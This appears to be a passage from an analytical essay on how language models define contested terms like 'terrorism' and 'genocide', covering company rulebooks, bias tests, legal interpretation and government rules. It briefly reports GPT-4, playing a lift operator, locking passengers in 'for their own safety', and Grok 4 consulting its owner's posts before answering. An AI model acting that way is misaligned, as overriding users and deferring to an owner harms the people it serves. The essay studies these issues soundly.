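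The experiment has little bearing on the argument. Ceresa and Ceresa deliberately left institutional and workplace vocabulary out of the situations they used to build the scale, which include a forgotten phone on a bench and a neighbour's fallen fence. A model could treat a lost phone as a matter for individual judgment and still describe a judge's powers accurately. The honesty and communal scores also aren't really comparable, because they use different opposites, and Ceresa and Ceresa warn against comparing such scores. They also say they measured internal representations, not behaviour.

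A more relevant test would give models the same words spoken by a judge in court, a retired judge at dinner and an actor on stage, and ask what happens to the person addressed. If models couldn't tell these cases apart, the argument would look much stronger.

### An experiment on "terrorism"

The studies of post-training compare models' opinions before and after it, and the study of state media has one suggestive result about autocracy. To test whether training can change a model's concept without changing its stance, a researcher would have to change how the training text uses one word and keep everything else the same.

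"Terrorism" is a good concept to test because definitions differ on whether a state's armed forces can commit it. OLMo 3 is a good model to use because its developer has released the training data and copies of the model from several stages of training. The researcher would write several thousand reports in which the forces of invented countries attack civilians to frighten them. Each report would have two versions, identical except that one calls the attack "terrorism" and the other "a war crime". Both terms condemn the attack, so the versions should differ much more in whether they apply the word "terrorism" to a state's forces than in how negatively they portray the attackers.

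The researcher would take copies of the model from before post-training, train some on the first version and the others on the second, and then give them all the same post-training. The researcher would need several copies of the model for each version, because two copies can differ by chance even after training on the same text. Before and after post-training, the researcher would ask every copy to define terrorism, label new attacks by soldiers and militants, and say how serious each attack was.

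| Difference between the two groups of copies | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Definitions and labels | The text changed the concept |
| Labels only | The text changed how the model uses the word, but not the definition it recites |
| Labels only for countries named in the reports | The model memorised the reports |
| Ratings of seriousness | The text changed the model's stance, perhaps as well as its concept |

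The comparison would also show whether post-training removes what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose that before post-training, the copies whose training text used "terrorism" apply the word to 70% of new attacks by soldiers, and the other copies apply it to 20%. If the figures afterwards are 45% and 35%, the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 10, so a fifth of the effect remains.

Running the usual ability and bias tests on both groups would show whether those tests miss the change. To test whether users notice it, the researcher could show people answers from one group and ask whether the model had relied on a disputed definition. The experiment couldn't show what developers intend, since the researcher would have planted the change. To learn that, someone would have to count how often the real training data applies "terrorism" to states and check whether the developer's records show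 that anyone had considered it.

Such experiments need not be very expensive. Training on only 6,400 articles shifted Llama 2's answers about China, and the models in most of these studies are small enough for a university to train. A larger model already trained on millions of documents about terrorism might change less, so a researcher would want to repeat the experiment on models of several sizes before applying the result to commercial chatbots.

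## Who decides which definition a model uses?

For most contested words, nobody directly chooses the definition a model uses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. Both companies ask for neutrality on disputed political questions but leave words such as "terrorism" largely undefined. The meaning in each answer therefore depends on the model's training, its instructions and the user. Governments also influence it, mainly through what they buy and what they forbid.

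### What the companies' rules leave open

The red lines in OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), forbid any use of the company's models to help with genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or terrorism. They list these crimes as examples of severe harm but give no test for identifying any of them. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

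The missing definitions usually make no difference, because a model would refuse a request for help bombing a market whichever definition of terrorism it used. They matter more when someone wants help raising money for an armed movement that some governments call terrorist and others support.

Developers and users can choose the definition within OpenAI's red lines. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications inside them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A company that builds a research tool on GPT could therefore tell the model to use the Global Terrorism Database's criteria. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may also take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions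 objectively and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

The new Spec also has guidance on using context, such as memories of past conversations, to work out what a user means. This helps when someone in Manchester asks for the legal definition of terrorism, since she probably wants the one in the Terrorism Act 2000. But the same memories may show which side she supports in a war, and choosing a definition to suit that side would just be flattering her.

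*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit in which 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each condition shows how much the answers vary by chance. Researchers could ask "What is terrorism?" in the same way to see whether memory changes the definition by more than this.

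According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI leaves so much to other people because it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. But OpenAI can't avoid the problem entirely, because when neither the developer nor the user specifies a definition, the model it trained still has to use one.

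Some of the new guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec would help with ambiguity collapse. According to Mowshowitz, GPT is supposed to cover all plausible readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification when necessary. But OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the rule is better evidence of what the company wants than of what GPT does.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deep political differences. Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information and prefer neutral words to loaded ones, but to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

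Anthropic's constitution for Claude also uses contested words. Anthropic says it uses "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, much as American courts read undefined words in a statute. It gives more guidance on "illegitimate" seizures of power, suggesting that Claude consider how someone is gaining power, whether anyone can hold them to account, and how openly they are acting. These questions come close to a definition, which a supporter of one-party "people's democracy" might well dispute.

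A request for neutral words is also hard to meet when a legal term assigns blame. Before November 2026, "alleged genocide" was a fair description of Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya. Since the International Court of Justice ruled against Myanmar, "alleged" leaves out the most important legal fact about the case, but "genocide" is still a condemnation, and no neutral word is as accurate.

### The companies' own tests of bias

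Both companies have built tests of their models' political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It checks for five kinds of bias, most of which require a judgment about contested words.

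| Kind of bias | What the grader penalises | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example with scare quotes, beyond factual disagreement | Whether a dispute over a word is factual |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question | Which words are slanted |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Whether "this was genocide" is an opinion |
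| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out views where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist | Which viewpoints are legitimate |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a "valid justification" | Which justifications are valid |

One of the charged questions begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the United States doesn't use its military at the border. Under the UN's 1974 definition, an invasion is an attack by a state's armed forces, so migrants cannot carry one out. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely. If the model replies that this isn't an invasion, the grader has to decide whether the reply corrects a factual mistake, which the rules allow, or dismisses the user's viewpoint, which they penalise. If the model accepts the word and builds on it, the grader could count that as escalation. Gallie's distinction between asking whether a picture is in oils and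 asking whether it is art would be useful here, but OpenAI's published summary of the rules includes nothing like it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores are about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The worst-case scores for those models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity score above zero for bias. The company used those answers to check the grader, so the test mostly measures how closely a model matches OpenAI's idea of objectivity. It may still detect real faults, because most people would consider a model biased if it volunteered its opinion on abortion.

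The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because slanted political questions are rare. If one response in a hundred is political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased, and if only one in a thousand is, up to 10% could be. OpenAI also designed the test around American English and left out answers that use web search, which a chatbot would probably use for a question about a recent war.

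Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for an argument in favour of the Republican approach. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini's higher score suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude models.

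Anthropic wrote instructions for Claude along with the test, according to Fortune (2025). They include using neutral terminology and being able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own.

Like the comparisons in *Poli-Bias*, this kind of test can miss a legal error that both answers share, such as failing to mention intent in two essays on whether a siege was genocide. It also favors treating both sides alike even when their claims are not equally sound. If one side argued that the Genocide Convention already protects political parties, the fairest answer would explain that it doesn't, which would make the two essays less alike.

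### When models read the same rule differently

A company could respond by writing more precise rules, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The paper starts from constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle picked at random from a list. In the second, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgments are used for further training. In both stages, how the model interprets the principle affects what the trained model learns.

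Many of the principles are vague. A model told to "minimize harm" could count only physical injuries as harm or also include damage to someone's reputation, and it might switch between the two definitions. Another principle favours the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", which could justify overriding what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 plays a lift operator who must obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. After a passenger says that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locks a couple in the lift for their own safety.

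He, Nadeem and colleagues measured disagreement by having a panel of models judge whether responses complied with rules, across 5,000 scenarios from the WildChat conversations. They used entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of judges who give verdict *i*. If five judges choose between "complies" and "doesn't comply", the entropy is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

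Two remedies borrowed from law each significantly reduced the disagreement. The first is to rewrite a rule to remove the ambiguity, as a government agency does when it turns a broad statute into detailed regulations. The second is to leave the rule alone but tell the judges how to interpret it, as interpretive conventions do for courts.

However, lower entropy doesn't mean the judges have found the right reading. A rule against praising terrorism would produce almost no disagreement if it defined terrorism as whatever the interior ministry calls terrorism, but it would also settle a real dispute in the government's favour. Some of the disagreement among judges about a contested concept may be legitimate, and a tighter rule removes it by deciding against one side.

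He, Nadeem and colleagues grant that vague rules can be a reasonable choice, because they make agreement easier, as vague treaty clauses do, and can adapt to new circumstances. But they argue that vague rules work when institutions exist to correct bad readings, and that AI training has no equivalent of an appeal court. That is a good reason to worry about vague rules, but building something like an appeal court would also address the problem.

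*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that any interpretation of a broad principle depends on culture and will probably vary with language and era, so it proposes supplementing the principles with a set of human decisions about particular cases from many cultures. For terrorism, the cases might include a market bombing, an attack on a police checkpoint and an air force bombing civilians, with reasons given for each decision.

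A set of cases decided by people would make the choice of definition easier to see and criticise, but somebody still has to choose who decides them. The set also needs to include hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult ones. When the people deciding a case disagree, the set could record the reasons on both sides, as courts do when judges dissent. Training on that record could make a model less likely to present one reading as the only one.

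### Definition by list

Another way to avoid defining a term is to list examples of it. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons published a set of hazard categories for testing AI safety that treats terrorism as a kind of violent crime. Meta built a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, around those categories. The filter's policy lists terrorism and genocide as examples of unlawful violence, alongside murder and kidnapping, but does not define terrorism or genocide.

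This is good enough for deciding whether to help with an attack, because the filter should refuse to help with terrorism and ordinary murder alike. It works less well for deciding whether a user has endorsed terrorism, because someone who writes approvingly of a raid on an army base might be praising terrorism, rebellion or lawful resistance.

Defining "terrorist group" as any group on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations gives clearer answers, because a model can check the list and different models will agree. But lists differ. The United States and the European Union list Hamas, while the UN Security Council doesn't. In February 2025 the United States added several Latin American drug cartels to its list, although their violence is mainly for profit and 22 U.S.C. § 2656f defines terrorism as politically motivated violence.

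Government lists of terrorist groups also change for reasons that have little to do with past attacks. In July 2025 the United States removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian group whose leader had become the country's president. A model that relied on the US list would have stopped calling it a terrorist group that month. An accurate answer about the group's earlier years would need to say when it was listed. People on every side can accept that the United States listed it from 2018 to 2025.

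### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. They must be "truth-seeking", which means putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means not manipulating their answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order describes DEI partly through a list of concepts, including systemic racism and unconscious bias, so it takes a position on which ideas are ideological while requiring models to be neutral.

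The order's exception for partisan judgments that the user asks for or can readily see may matter more for definitions. Under it, a reply that begins "Under 22 U.S.C. § 2656f" would seem safer than one that simply calls an attack terrorism. Developers can also meet the requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give the model. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to put the two conditions into contracts and to ask sellers for documents on how their models work and what uses they allow.

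The order doesn't regulate ordinary chatbots, but it could still affect them because selling one model to both the government and the public is cheaper than maintaining two. The Decoder describes Anthropic's neutrality measures as an attempt to satisfy current political demands in the United States. Both companies published their tests within four months of the order, which is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because companies also have commercial reasons to avoid offending half of their customers.

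China's rules go further. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites separatism, damages the country's image or promotes terrorism or extremism. The measures don't define these terms, but other laws do. China's Counter-Terrorism Law, for instance, defines terrorism to include "propositions" as well as actions that use violence or intimidation for political ends, which is much broader than the US definition in § 2656f.

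A technical standard sets numerical requirements for applying the measures. The version that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 requires a provider to have one set of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a provider cannot pass by refusing everything political. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

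These rules mostly control whether the model answers and what it may conclude. A model could recite the Genocide Convention perfectly and still comply, as long as it never applied the definition to China. Foreign companies face similar but milder pressure. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows changes that local law requires and commits the company to being transparent about significant ones. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws.

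### Grok and its owner's opinions

A model may also defer to someone no rule mentions. Just after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering divisive questions. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the model's standing instructions.

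A few days later, xAI explained that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions to require independent analysis and to forbid relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison's question was about stance, but a similar search could just as easily affect a definition if someone asked Grok whether it considered an attack terrorism and it found a post by Musk that used the word. The case is also unusual because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had learned to defer to Musk in training, users would have seen only the answer.

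Models have continued to differ in what they retrieve since the change. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test that forced two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts on X, Musk's social network, in 41%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The test doesn't show that the sources caused the choices, still less that Musk did, but it illustrates that telling a model to think independently doesn't determine what it retrieves before answering.

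### Comparing the authorities

A model could arguably take its definition of a contested term from the treaty text, the courts, scholars, the user, the developer or the state. These sources help in different ways with a question such as whether the strikes on Iran in February 2026 were aggression.

| Authority | What it offers on the strikes |
|---|---|
| Treaty text | Force is lawful in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", with no definition of "armed attack" |
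| Courts | No ruling on the strikes, but an earlier one that arming a militia isn't an armed attack |
| Scholars | Mostly a judgment that the strikes were illegal, with some dissent |
| User | Whichever test the user names |
| Developer | A request for balance and neutral wording |
| State | Self-defence according to Washington, aggression according to Tehran |

The treaty text is the best source for a definition when the question is what the law protects or forbids. States negotiated it and agreed to be bound by it, and anyone can check a model's answer against it. But a treaty often leaves the hardest terms open to interpretation, and it can preserve an old political compromise that many people now regret, such as the exclusion of political groups from those protected by the Genocide Convention.

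Courts can interpret a definition's open words in a real case after hearing both sides, and they publish their reasons. But they are slow. The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice in November 2019 and got a judgment seven years later. A model that refused to discuss genocide until a court had ruled would have been useless on the subject for most of that time. The court's judgments also formally bind only the states in the case, although lawyers everywhere treat its reading of a treaty as highly persuasive.

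Scholars can respond to events within days, and they cover far more of them than courts do, but it is hard to know what most scholars think. More than a hundred experts signed the letter against the strikes on Iran, but nobody knows how many declined to sign. Even a real consensus is not binding, though it is the best evidence available on most unsettled questions.

The user has a claim to choose the definition because she knows why she is asking. A historian may want a definition of genocide that covers the Khmer Rouge's political victims, while a lawyer preparing a case needs the Genocide Convention's. Nobody else should overrule that choice. But a user can also pick a definition because it gives the verdict she wants, then post the verdict online as the model's independent finding. The model should therefore state the definition alongside the conclusion, so that other readers can see it.

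Developers have no mandate to decide what political terms mean, and they have commercial reasons to avoid angering customers and governments. But only they can set a default for the millions of users who don't specify a definition. A published default is better than an accidental one because people can criticise it and competitors can choose differently. The case for letting developers decide is stronger for procedural questions, such as whether a model should name the definition it is using, than for substantive ones, such as which reading of "armed attack" is correct.

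A state has authority over its own statutes. If Parliament changes the Terrorism Act, a model that still gives the old British definition is wrong. An elected government can also claim to speak for more people than a company or a law faculty can. But its claim to define international terms is weak, because it is often a party to the dispute. If a model used the US or Iranian government's definition of "self-defence", it would let that government set the standard for judging its own conduct. A good answer can still report each government's argument and attribute it to that government.

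Treaties and courts mostly don't settle the definition of "democracy", and scholars disagree about the concept itself. The choice then falls to the user, who may not know that rival conceptions exist, or to the developer, who would prefer not to choose between them. A developer that declines to choose leaves the question open only if it trains the model to mention more than one conception.
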